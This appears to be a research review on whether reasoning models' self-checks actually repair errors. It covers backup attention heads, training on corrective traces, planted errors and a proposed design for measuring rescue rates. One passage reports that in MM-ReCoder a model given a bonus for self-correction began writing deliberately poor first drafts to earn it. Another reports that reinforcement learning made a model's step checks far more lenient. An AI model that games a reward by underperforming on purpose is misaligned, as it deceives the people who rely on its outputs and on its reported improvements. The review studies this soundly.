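This shows that the model can be made to use some checks it had ignored, so it had not lost the information in them. But the 51 per cent applies only to cases selected because the model had ignored its check. It doesn't measure how often models ignore correct checks, or what steering would do to runs where the model already used its check. Since every answer in the sample was wrong, steering could only help or do nothing, and almost any disturbance might help a little. In another of their tests that began with wrong answers, random vectors led to right ones in 21 to 77 per cent of cases, depending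 on the model and problem set. We therefore need to compare the 51 per cent with the effect of random vectors on the same cases before crediting all of it to the steering direction.

### Networks that compensate for missing parts

Researchers encountered the measurement problem behind this debate in ablation studies before anyone applied it to written checks. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a language model with 7 billion parameters completes factual statements. They measured each layer's importance by its direct contribution to the predicted word and by how much the prediction suffered when they ablated the layer. For most layers, the effect of ablation was smaller than the direct contribution, although they had expected it to be larger because ablating a layer could also disrupt later layers that depend on it.

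When one layer of a language model is ablated, later layers can compensate. "The Hydra Effect" describes a prompt on which ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more than before, which made up for part of the lost contribution. The effect is named after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. This compensation is surprising because the model was trained without any of the methods that randomly switch off parts of a network, which would encourage it to keep spares.

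Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this difficulty into a way of finding backups. They remove the primary parts first and then measure how much more each remaining part matters:

growth = effect of removing a part once the primary parts are gone − effect of removing it from the intact network

The effect is how much the model's output changes. Taking the difference in effect between the two conditions excludes parts that matter equally in both, which a search of the damaged network alone would include.

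They also prove that this second condition can be necessary. Suppose one head adds to the output only when the primary heads are silent, and another head never adds anything. In the intact network, both heads can have the same activations, and removing either one can have no effect. No method that scores each part of the intact network separately can then distinguish the backup from the useless head. When the primary heads are removed, only the backup adds to the output.

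The main test used GPT-2 small, an old model whose workings researchers have mapped unusually well. The model has to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. Three attention heads are mainly responsible for copying "Mary" to the output. Removing all three lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads identified in earlier research compensate for most of the loss. Removing the primary and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

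When heads were ranked by growth, a documented backup came above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact network. Gong and colleagues then checked whether any damage of the same size would have exposed the backups. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that did similar damage at a similar depth. With the 16 best matches, the 94 per cent fell to 40 per cent, which is no better than chance.

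To test whether these heads cause the recovery, they removed the primary heads and froze the documented backups at their outputs from the intact network, so that the backups could not respond. The preference for "Mary" fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads with the highest growth lowered it by 0.90, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with wide variation.

Growth is an excellent guide to backups in one well-studied circuit but, so far, a weak guide in general. Across 12 further tests on four kinds of mechanism, growth agreed with the freezing results in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

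### Does a backup switch on?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) question whether these components are backups. They argue that apparent self-repair comes from components that always work the same way, and that these seem to switch on when others are ablated because researchers compare only two conditions, intact and ablated.

The researchers had models judge whether factual statements were true or false. In each of four models, one or two neurons, called the core, carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the core's signal on a scale, λ, instead of just removing it. At λ = 1, the core has its normal activation. At λ = 0, it has the value midway between those for the true and false versions of the statement, and at λ = −1, it has the value for the opposite version. The usual methods, which set an activation to zero or to an average, put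 it at a different point on this scale for each statement.

They then measured how much another part of the network contributed to the correct verdict at each value of λ, and found roughly a straight line:

contribution = own effect + γλ

A part with a negative γ is a counterweight. Suppose its own effect is 1 and γ is −3. It contributes −2 when the core is intact, which works against the correct verdict, and 1 when the core's signal is removed. A researcher who saw only these two values would probably think the part had switched on to compensate, though its contribution followed the same rule in both cases. The contribution of a part that did switch on after a failure would stay level until the core's signal had fallen far enough, and then rise.

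Of the 81 parts that Ahmad and colleagues examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to each part's contributions at three values of λ predicted its contributions halfway between those values, with a typical error of 9 per cent of the part's range. The line holds only within the core's normal activation range. The researchers chose parts whose weights favour words for true or false, so the proportion of counterweights may be different elsewhere.

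They report the same pattern in the GPT-2 circuit, where seven of the ten heads they could test follow the line, all as counterweights. This conflicts less with Gong and colleagues' findings than it seems to, because a counterweight would pass both the matched-set test and the freezing test. The matched sets of heads show that the size of the damage alone doesn't expose the backups, but a counterweight also responds only to the particular signal it opposes. Freezing a counterweight would also stop it from changing. Gong and colleagues themselves found that the backups already contributed something in the intact network and responded more as more of the primary heads were removed.

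On both accounts, these heads help preserve the answer after an ablation. The accounts differ on whether the heads respond to a failure or simply to a change in their input. The same doubt applies to written checks. After an experimenter edits the text, a model might write "wait" because the text looks odd, without having found the error.

### From components to written steps

The basic comparison works well for checks. A check's growth is the effect of deleting it when the first attempt fails minus the effect of deleting it when the first attempt is sound. The True-Thinking Score averages its two effects, but subtracting one from the other would also distinguish a backup from a step that always matters. Runs with sound first attempts correspond to the intact network, so deleting checks from those runs alone can't reveal a backup.

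Edits to the written reasoning also need a control, like matched damage. In the hall example, an experimenter could change "340 + 68 = 408" to "340 + 58 = 398", which gives the wrong total, or to "360 + 48 = 408", which is just as large an edit but keeps the total right. If the model corrects or abandons its result equally often after both edits, it is reacting to the edit rather than the error.

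Other parts of the method fit reasoning traces less well. An attention head is present in every run, and an experimenter can remove it and leave everything else in place. A check doesn't exist until the model writes it, its content depends on what went wrong, and the model may write a new one if it is deleted. Failing runs also occur in ordinary use, whereas researchers remove heads only in experiments, so the discovery of backup heads doesn't make it much more likely that written checks are backups.

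Freezing the check in a failing run is particularly awkward, because we would have to replace it with the one the model writes when nothing has gone wrong. In the hall example, that check begins "369 + 39 = 408", so the model could copy the right answer from it. We could instead write a check that approves 359, but this would add a false assurance as well as block the correction.

Written errors also lack an obvious scale like λ. The number 403 is halfway between 398 and 408, but it is just as wrong as 398 and may be easier or harder to notice. Researchers can vary how many errors a trace contains or how conspicuous they are, but neither has a natural unit, so a straight line on such a scale would not show that a check responds in proportion to the error.

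## Whether training on checks improves repair or the first attempt

Reasoning models that write longer traces tend to be more accurate, even though their checks seldom change an answer. If checks are backups, some of the extra accuracy comes from correcting runs that would otherwise fail. The main rival explanation is that the benefit arises in training. A model that learns from traces full of checks may get more of its first attempts right, which leaves fewer errors for its own checks to correct. Kang and colleagues favour this explanation, and their training experiments are the best-known evidence for it.

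### Cutting the training traces short

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, training them further to imitate traces written by reasoning models. They chose traces that ended correctly and stated the right answer more than six times. From these they made six training sets, cutting the traces after the first candidate answer in one set, after the second in another, and so on up to the sixth. Each set contained 28 million tokens, so the set with the shortest traces covered more problems (6,754) than the set with the longest (3,405).

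Training on the longest traces worked best. With traces from Qwen3-8B, average accuracy was 4.05 points higher than after training on the shortest. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points. Reasoning after the first answer added only 0.3, although the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens per run at that stage.

Kang and colleagues suggest that longer traces show a model several ways of solving the same problem. The models may instead have learned to check more during the first attempt, in which case checking would still explain the improvement. However, first attempts were about the same length regardless of the training set, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

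The experiment was also unlikely to teach repair. Kang and colleagues say that every trace in all six sets solves its problem correctly, so the first answer in each must already have been right, and the rest of the trace only confirmed it.

They therefore ran another experiment with about 6,000 problems. For each problem they had one trace in which Qwen3-8B replaced a wrong answer with a right one, and one in which every candidate answer was right. They varied the share of problems whose corrective trace was used for training. The table shows how often a wrong candidate answer was followed by a right one after training.

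| Share of corrective traces | Llama, wrong then right | Llama, accuracy | Qwen, wrong then right | Qwen, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 26.9% | 4.1% | 44.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 4.6% | 44.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 43.1% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 25.6% | 4.3% | 44.4% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 26.6% | 3.6% | 44.1% |

Neither model shows a trend, so imitating corrections doesn't seem to have taught them to correct mistakes. But these percentages count pairs of answers, not runs, so they are not rescue rates. Also, the mistakes in the training traces were made by Qwen3-8B, not by the models being trained. That may matter, because the terminal agents that learned from repairs of their own unfinished work did gain more after their first candidates.

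Reinforcement learning also mainly improved the first answer in two models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after training. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter model, while the contribution of later reasoning rose by 0.1 and 0.3 points.

### Better first attempts leave fewer runs to rescue

A small change in the contribution of later reasoning can conceal a larger change in the rescue rate. The earlier formula for the average effect can be rewritten as:

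average effect = r − (r + d)p

If the rescue rate r and the damage rate d stay the same, each point of first-attempt accuracy p that a model gains lowers the average effect of later reasoning by r + d points. Suppose 70 per cent of a model's first answers are right and later reasoning adds 2 points, a net gain equal to 6.7 per cent of the wrong first answers. Reinforcement learning then raises first-answer accuracy to 77.7 per cent, and later reasoning adds 2.1 points. Only 22.3 per cent of first answers are now wrong, so the net gain equals 9.4 per cent of them. By this measure, repair has improved by about two-fifths, but later reasoning adds only 0.1 points more to accuracy than before.

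This objection is much weaker for the fine-tuning experiments. The same two models got more than half of the problems wrong in the corrective experiment, so a few extra right answers would only slightly reduce the number left to repair. If accuracy was similar when Kang and colleagues varied the length of the traces, a contribution of 0.3 points means repair barely improved.

Reinforcement learning can improve repair without improving the first attempt. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Confident First, Reflective Second*, trained a model that answers a question about a video, may fetch more frames, and then confirms or changes its answer. They rewarded it for a correct final answer, with a bonus for corrections. On LongVideoBench, a set of questions about long videos, first-answer accuracy stayed at about 58 per cent, while re-examination went from lowering accuracy by 0.7 points to raising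 it by 3.3. The bonus probably explains part of the difference from Kang and colleagues' results, and the new frames probably explain more. The model repaired about 26 per cent of its wrong answers when it fetched frames, compared with 6 per cent when it only looked again at the frames it had. The results come from one model, with one run of each training method.

Lin and colleagues also point out that rewarding the final answer does less to encourage a correct first answer when a model is good at repair. At fixed r and d, an extra point of first-attempt accuracy raises final accuracy by only 1 − r − d points. They therefore rewarded the first answer separately, and first-answer accuracy on LongVideoBench rose to 62.3 per cent. Re-examination then added 2.9 points instead of 3.3, but fewer first answers were wrong. As a share of wrong first answers, both gains are just under 8 per cent.

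### Tiny transformers that check every step

Kang and colleagues count any check before the first answer as part of the first attempt, so their results can't separate better reasoning from better checking at that stage. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied transformers whose checks they could switch off. They trained these networks from scratch on multiplication and Sudoku. The networks had 1, 4 or 16 million parameters and used no natural language.

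To multiply 17 by 24, such a model starts from 17 × 24 + 0. It removes the 4 and writes 17 × 20 + 68, then removes the 2 and writes 17 × 0 + 408, which gives the answer. After each step it writes a verdict, and if it rejects the step, it returns to the previous line and tries again. With checking switched off, it accepts every step.

Yu and colleagues prove a condition under which checking helps. Let μ be the chance that a proposed step is right, e₋ the chance that the model rejects a right step, and e₊ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the model can retry as often as it likes:

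chance that an accepted step is right = μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊]

Suppose a model's proposed step is right with probability μ, and its check rejects right steps at rate e₋ and accepts wrong ones at rate e₊. The probability that an accepted step is right is at least μ when e₋ + e₊ ≤ 1, meaning that the model is at least as likely to accept a right step as a wrong one. With μ at 90 per cent, e₋ at 20 and e₊ at 30, an accepted step is right 96 per cent of the time. The gain compounds, so over ten steps accuracy rises from 35 to 66 per cent.

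This condition seems far easier to meet than the earlier break-even condition for reviewing a finished answer, but the two are consistent. When the model wrongly rejects a correct step, it tries the step again, and an accurate model will usually get it right again, so false rejections rarely do damage. But this assumes that each retry has the same chance of success. A model that has just got a step wrong may not know how to do it, and Yu and colleagues show that the limit on false rejections is stricter in that case.

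False rejections also use up attempts. For a problem with n steps, the expected number of attempts is:

n / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊]

If μ is 90 per cent and a problem takes ten steps, a model that rejects 80 per cent of right steps and accepts 10 per cent of wrong ones needs about 53 attempts. With the two error rates swapped, it needs about 11. The first model would be more accurate with unlimited attempts, since 95 per cent of the steps it accepts are right, compared with 91 per cent for the second. With a limit, though, it may run out of attempts before it finishes. Yu and colleagues conclude that false rejections are the worse kind of error in practice.

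### What learning to check adds before any checking

The table compares models that learned to give one verdict per step with models that never learned to check. The results are for the harder problems among those of the sizes used in training.

| Model | Never learned to check | Learned to check, checks off | Learned to check, checks on | Right steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 1 million | 2.0% | 52.7% | 44.6% | 37.6% |
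| Multiplication, 4 million | 37.3% | 56.9% | 62.2% | 23.6% |
| Multiplication, 16 million | 65.9% | 65.2% | 76.7% | 13.9% |
| Sudoku, 4 million | 3.3% | 40.9% | 46.3% | 1.9% |
| Sudoku, 16 million | 48.8% | 50.1% | 53.1% | 4.3% |

For the smaller models, learning to check greatly improved accuracy even with checking turned off, as the rival explanation predicts. Yu and colleagues think that predicting verdicts improves the network's internal representation of the problem. The models that learned to check also trained again on the same worked examples, which could have helped by itself. But the smallest multiplication model also had this extra training when it learned to give a separate verdict on each part of a step, and its accuracy rose only from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent.

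The largest multiplication model shows the opposite pattern. Learning to check did not improve its accuracy when it answered without checking, but using the checks added 11.5 points. A model can therefore have either benefit without the other.

Checking lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 8 points, although its two error rates add up to far less than 100 per cent. The theorem's assumptions don't hold here because attempts were limited, and the model took its most likely step first but chose retries partly at random. A false rejection could therefore replace its best guess with a worse one.

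Checks helped most where errors were easy to see, as in Sudoku, where a wrong entry often breaks a rule. An error in multiplication shows up only if the model recalculates. The Sudoku model with 4 million parameters, trained to check each cell, solved 5.2 per cent of the harder puzzles with checks off, 16.9 per cent when it could retry a step, and 45.7 per cent when it could also return to an earlier board after repeated rejections.

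### How reinforcement learning changed the checks

Yu and colleagues then rewarded the models for correct final answers. On the harder problems of sizes seen in training, 24 of 42 results improved by at least 3 points. On problems larger than any in training, only 8 of 42 improved by at least 1 point.

In the multiplication model with 4 million parameters, unchecked accuracy rose by 16.7 points after reinforcement learning, to 73.6 per cent, while the contribution of checking fell from 5.3 to 3.4 points. This resembles Kang and colleagues' result, but checking contributed less because there were fewer errors to remove. The checks removed about 12 per cent of errors before reinforcement learning and 13 per cent after it. In the model with 16 million parameters, however, the share of errors removed fell from 33 to 24 per cent.

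The verdicts became more lenient. In the 4-million-parameter model, false rejections fell from 23.6 to 1.8 per cent, while false acceptances rose from 2.4 to 55.5 per cent. This shift reduces the number of attempts and is easy to learn, since the model only has to approve more steps. If the checker had become better at telling right steps from wrong ones, both kinds of error would have fallen.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to stop checking. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues made checking optional and replaced the model's verdicts with their own to control the error rates. When they rejected 10 per cent of correct steps, the model learned to check about 60 per cent of its steps. When they rejected 40 per cent, it stopped checking altogether. If large models respond in the same way, their frequent checks are some evidence that checking raised their reward during training.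 Yu and colleagues caution that nobody knows how well findings from such small networks transfer to language models.

### Training on planted errors

If ordinary traces contain too few corrections, more can be added, but a model that imitates corrective traces may also learn to make the mistakes in them. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) took correct solutions to four-digit multiplications and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, planted one to four errors in a fifth of them, and followed each error with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. To avoid teaching the errors, they trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to write the admission and the correction, but not the error.

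Multiplication accuracy improved by less than 5 points. On Sudoku, two models gained roughly 10 points and the third gained nothing.

The models had learned to correct planted errors but not natural ones. To test this, Wu and colleagues cut traces off just after an error and let the model continue. The natural errors came from a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions. Qwen2.5 recognised 94 per cent of planted errors in Sudoku and 8 per cent of natural ones. Gemma 3 recognised 83 and 20 per cent in multiplication. Qwen2.5 did better at recognising natural errors in multiplication, at 78 per cent, but it corrected only 40 per cent of them, compared with 99 per cent of planted errors. In a quarter of its failures it wrote the original mistake again, sometimes straight after admitting it. (The test looked only at the next two steps, so it missed later recoveries.)

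The planted errors were similar in kind to natural ones, but they occurred in different places. For at least 95% of natural mistakes in multiplication, the program that planted errors produced exactly the same wrong step at least once in 10,000 tries. However, the program planted errors at random, mostly at steps the model could do, whereas natural errors occur at steps where the model may well go wrong again when it recalculates.

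Training a model on its own errors may not be enough to improve repair either. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), training on verified corrections made two Qwen3 models better at predicting the text of a correction but did not reliably help them recover from an error. The pilot used only 20 to 25 test questions, and the models already answered 86 to 92 per cent of them correctly, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

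### Rewarding verdicts and revisions

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained verification directly. They gave models their own solutions and rewarded them only for correctly judging whether each was right. They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving the problem. The table shows accuracy and length averaged over six sets of mathematics problems. Its last two columns show how often the models correctly judged another model's solutions.

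| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 | 46% | 62% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 | 55% | 66% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 | 69% | 70% |

Models trained only to judge answers were about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them, and they used far fewer tokens. This fits the explanation that training on checks improves the first attempt, because shorter traces leave less room for repair. But Chen, Wang and colleagues report only the accuracy of final answers, so some of the benefit could come from better checks within those shorter traces. Training models to solve problems did not reliably improve their judgement, and it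 lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's judgement score from 60 to 55 per cent.

Some measures of reflection do not distinguish repairing an error from getting the answer right the first time. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) counts every reflection in a correct response as effective, so in the hall example a check that confirms 369 scores the same as one that corrects 359 to 369. *SVSR* (2026), which trains models to verify and revise their reasoning about images and text, reports separately how often the models correct wrong answers and how often they change right answers to wrong ones.

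When a model is rewarded for improving between two attempts, it can also earn the reward by starting badly. In *MM-ReCoder* (2026), a model writes code to reproduce a chart and then revises it. When the reward included a bonus for self-correction, the model began to produce extremely poor first versions. Without the bonus, and with half of the training spent on single attempts, the model repeated its first version in 63 per cent of cases, and the average improvement was only 0.05 per cent. Revision improved much more when the training compared several revisions of the same first version, so that a worse start could no longer earn a higher reward.

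## How to measure what checks contribute on failing runs

No experiment so far has compared a reasoning model's own failing runs with and without checks while holding everything else fixed. Kang and colleagues stopped natural runs at the first answer, but this removed all later reasoning, not just the checks. Theron came closest by continuing faulty and sound partial solutions under several conditions, but used ordinary instruction-following models and altered their stated confidence instead of their checks. The design below is a proposal that combines existing methods.

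1. Run the model on many problems at its usual settings and save the full traces.
2. Cut each trace straight after its first candidate answer. The text up to that point is the prefix.
3. Grade the candidate answer against the known solution.
4. Keep every failing prefix (one with a wrong answer) and a random sample of the right ones.
5. Have the model continue each prefix several times under each of four conditions.
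6. Compare how often the continuations end right, separately for failing and right prefixes, and reweight the results to match the original runs.

For an agent, the prefix is a state of the computer, which researchers can recreate by replaying its commands.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against removing the randomness from the model's choice of words to make results less noisy, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can move the noise to where more sampling won't reduce it. In this design, it would also change which runs fail.

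### Four ways to continue the same run

The table shows the four conditions with invented results, which match the earlier example where 5 of 50 failing runs recover without the check.

| Condition | What happens after the prefix | Failing prefixes that end right | Right prefixes that end right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free continuation | The model continues as usual | 50% | 99.7% |
| Neutral text | Neutral text replaces the first check, then the model continues as usual | 30% | 99.8% |
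| Checks suppressed | The model reasons for the same length but cannot check | 10% | 99.9% |
| Immediate answer | The model must answer at once | 6% | 99.9% |

The rescue rate is the difference in accuracy on failing prefixes between free continuation and continuation with checks suppressed, which is 40 percentage points here. The same comparison on right prefixes gives a damage rate of 0.2 per cent. Replacing only the first check lowers accuracy on failing prefixes by 20 points, so in this example later checks make up for half of its loss. Other reasoning after the first answer adds 4 points, which is the difference between suppressing checks and answering immediately.

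The suppressed condition gives the baseline rate of recoveries that would happen anyway, which can be high. When Theron let Qwen2.5-7B continue from just after an error, with nothing altered, 21 per cent of the continuations reached the right answer.

A program can suppress checks by discarding any sentence that starts one and having the model write another. Unlike Long and colleagues' method, this adds no false assurance to the trace. The program could recognise checks by adapting the method in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which asks a language model whether a step is reflective and then whether the reflection affirms what came before. Only the first question is suitable here, because a check's outcome isn't known when it begins, and suppressing just the confirmatory checks would leave the corrective ones in place.

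Equal length is harder to arrange. A model that has stated an answer and is not allowed to check it can do little except repeat itself or try a new approach. A new approach that reaches a different answer can expose an error just as a check would, so researchers should report the rescue rate both with and without new approaches allowed in the suppressed condition.

The neutral text should also not help the model solve the problem. In the hall example, restating the question would give the model the numbers it needs to start again. A sentence such as "The organisers will print the tickets next week" fills the space without helping. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) used a similar control on models that reason about images, replacing the words that introduce a reflection with a neutral continuation. This changed the paper's two measures by at most 0.8 percentage points, so the wording alone did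 not explain the behaviour.

### Which runs to keep

Most correct runs provide little information about rescues, so continuing all of them would waste effort. Political scientists have the same problem when they study wars, which are rare. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe a dataset of 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 were at war. They recommend keeping all the wars and a small random sample of the rest, then correcting for the selection. This can save up to 99 per cent of the variable cost of collecting data.

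Fixing the number of runs from each group also removes a source of chance variation. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026), which is about choosing training examples for forecasting models, shows that uniform sampling does worse when events are rare, because the number of rare examples then varies by chance.

King and Zeng warn against selecting the two groups in ways that make them differ in some other respect. In their example, a study compares liver cancer patients from a hospital with a random sample of the population, but people who reach a hospital also differ in how readily they seek care. The equivalent mistake would be to take faulty prefixes from every problem but correct ones only from problems the model sometimes gets wrong. Theron chose correct prefixes from such problems and matched them to the faulty ones by depth. This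 makes the two groups easier to compare, but the resulting damage rate doesn't apply to the easy problems that make up most of a strong model's work, whereas a rate measured on a random sample of all correct prefixes does.

The sample of right prefixes should be large because damage is rare. With 200 right prefixes and a damage rate of 0.2 per cent, we would expect fewer than one damaged run. Even if we saw none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5 per cent. If we saw none in about 1,000 right prefixes, that limit would fall to 0.3 per cent.

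Suppose we keep 200 failing prefixes and 1,000 right ones from 4,000 runs. Each failing prefix represents one run and each right prefix represents 3.8. If we forgot these weights and averaged over the 1,200 prefixes, checks would seem to add about 6.5 points to accuracy, when the true figure is 1.8. Where prefixes have many different chances of selection, a researcher can use the Hájek estimator, which *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies to failure rates. If y is the outcome for a prefix and π is its chance of selection:

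estimate = Σ(y/π) / Σ(1/π)

### How many runs the design needs

At a failure rate of 5 per cent, it takes about 4,000 runs to obtain 200 failing prefixes. If we treat a 40 per cent rescue rate as a simple share of these, its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is:

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points

The rescue rate is the difference between the rates in two conditions, which are 50 and 10 per cent in the table. If each prefix gets one continuation per condition and the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is √((0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9)/200), or about 4.1 points, which is about a tenth of the 40-point effect.

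Now suppose a researcher measures only average accuracy, comparing one batch of runs with checks and another without. She wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 95 to 96.8 per cent, using the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. The standard calculation for two proportions, which the software library *evalci* (2026) also uses, gives:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.968 × 0.032) / 0.018² ≈ 1,900 runs in each batch

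She therefore needs about 3,800 runs in total, almost as many as the proposed design requires. Even then, she has a one in five chance of missing the effect, and if she finds it, she still won't know the rescue rate.

Continuing the same prefixes with and without checks is much more efficient, even for measuring the average. Miller recommends such paired comparisons because much of the noise comes from differences between questions, which cancel out. In the original invented batch, the check improves the outcome of 2 per cent of runs and worsens 0.2 per cent, so the variance of the difference is 0.022 − 0.018² = 0.0217. The calculation becomes:

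n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0217 / 0.018² ≈ 525 prefixes

This figure is rough because the check would change the outcome of only about 12 of the 525 prefixes. It also assumes that only the check can change an answer. With pairing, 525 prefixes might be enough to detect the average effect, but only about 26 of them would be failing ones, so the rescue rate would have a standard error of nearly 10 points. Estimating that rate precisely would require more failing runs.

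More continuations per prefix help up to a point. Miller works out a case where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent across questions. Going from one answer per question to four halves the variance, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. The same would be true of failing prefixes whose chances of recovery varied this way. Eight continuations per condition, as Theron used, seems sensible for failing prefixes, with perhaps two for right ones. That comes to 6,400 continuations of failing prefixes and 8,000 of right ones, about half of Theron's total.

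### Runs on the same problem are not independent

Eight continuations of one prefix share the same mistake, and two failing runs on one problem often do too. Treating them as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. Miller found that standard errors on one reading test tripled after accounting for questions that shared a passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small.

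If the 200 failing prefixes come from only 50 problems, four from each, and outcomes on the same problem have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large, and the standard error rises from 3.5 points to 5.5. The 200 prefixes then carry about as much information as 80 independent ones. Running many problems once or twice each therefore works better than running a few problems many times, which Kang and colleagues had to do with AIME. To estimate the uncertainty, a researcher can repeatedly draw whole problems at random, with all their prefixes and continuations, and recalculate the rescue rate each time.

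This matters if the result should apply to new problems. If it only needs to apply to this set, the choice of problems adds no noise and only the randomness in the model's answers remains, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains.

The rescue rate may also differ between groups of runs. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) prompted models to reflect on their answers to HotpotQA, a question set on which reflection had lowered performance. On medium-difficulty questions, reflection helped when most or all of a model's sampled answers were wrong and often hurt when half or more were right. Measuring r and d within each group would show whether the rates themselves differ or only the number of errors.

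Small groups give imprecise estimates. If we split 200 failing prefixes into four groups of 50, each group's rescue rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The rates of two groups would have to differ by about 27 points for us to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A researcher should choose a few groups in advance, for example by difficulty or type of error, and correct for the number of comparisons.

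### What could make the result misleading

A model may write a new check after the program suppresses the first. The program can remove most of these by suppressing every check it detects, but any classifier will miss some. Reviewers should read a sample of the suppressed continuations and report how many still contain a check. If 10 per cent do, and those checks work as well as the others, a true rescue rate of 40 per cent will be measured as 36 per cent.

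Silent recovery can also hide rescues. The immediate-answer condition gives a direct estimate of how often this recovery happens, because a failing prefix that leads to a right answer there has recovered without further reasoning, unless the grader misread the first answer. The researcher should check these cases by hand. In the other conditions, the researcher should grade the trace's conclusion as well as the final response. The two grades measure different things, and if they disagree, no further analysis will combine them into one figure.

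Altering the text may disturb the model for reasons unrelated to checking. As a control, the program can discard and rewrite the same number of ordinary sentences in another batch of continuations. If accuracy falls by the same amount, the interruptions caused the drop. A second control is to compare two batches produced under identical conditions, where any apparent effect must be an artefact. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses this control in another setting.

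Even with these controls, the altered text isn't fully natural, and the results can depend a lot on how the check is removed. Bogdan and colleagues measured which sentences influence later ones in two ways. They first rewrote the trace from a given sentence onwards, then left the text intact but blocked the network's attention to that sentence. The two sets of results were positively correlated in 19 of 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20. Some of the gap is noise, and some may arise because blocking attention is meant to isolate direct effects. But a rescue rate that appears under only one method of removal still deserves less trust.

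The design also misses checks that correct an error before the first candidate answer. To include them, a researcher could have a judge model find the first wrong step in each trace and cut there instead, whether or not the model later recovered. The judge that Theron used found the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions from a standard test and correctly cleared 97 of 100 sound ones. But false alarms matter more when errors are rare. If 5 per cent of traces contain an error, a judge with those rates would locate the error exactly in about 4 per cent of all traces and flag a sound trace in about 3 per cent. Someone would have to confirm each flagged error before using it.

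Finally, a check may share the misunderstanding that caused the first attempt to fail. Naturally occurring failing runs include such cases in their usual proportion, which correctly lowers the measured rescue rate. Reporting separate rates for arithmetic slips and misreadings would make it safer to apply the results to other tasks. A researcher could also add a condition that tells the model which step is wrong. If the model recovers, its own checks had missed an error it could repair. If it doesn't, the problem may be too hard for it. The results can't predict the rescue rate for kinds of mistakes missing from the sample.

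### What a paper should report

The most useful thing a paper can publish is the number of runs that started right and wrong, and how each group ended under every condition. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BiVerify*, provide a good example for checks outside a trace. BiVerify is a program in which several agents test a finished answer against the problem's conditions, go through the solution step by step, and revise it if either test fails. Zou and colleagues tried it on 170 mathematics problems with seven model settings:

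| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 521 | 22 | 543 |
| Wrong at first | 261 | 386 | 647 |

BiVerify corrected 40.3 per cent of the wrong answers and changed 4.1 per cent of the right ones to wrong. Readers can use these two rates to estimate its effect on other models, which they can't do from the average gain of 20.1 points alone. For example, if the same rates held for a model that got 95 per cent of its first answers right, BiVerify would lower accuracy by about 1.8 points.

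Zou and colleagues also report that another 27 wrong answers became right at some stage and then wrong again, which a comparison of first and last answers would miss. A finished answer doesn't change by itself, so the baseline without BiVerify is the first answer. But no condition gives the model the same amount of extra work without checking, so some corrections may come from solving the problem again.

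Breaking down the counts by model would also help. With DeepSeek-Flash in thinking mode, accuracy was 88.8 per cent both before and after BiVerify. The results for separate problem sets show that BiVerify spoiled at least one right answer and corrected at least one wrong one, but not how many. The 647 wrong answers also come from at most 170 problems, so they are far from independent. Zou and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole problems when they compare BiVerify with another method.

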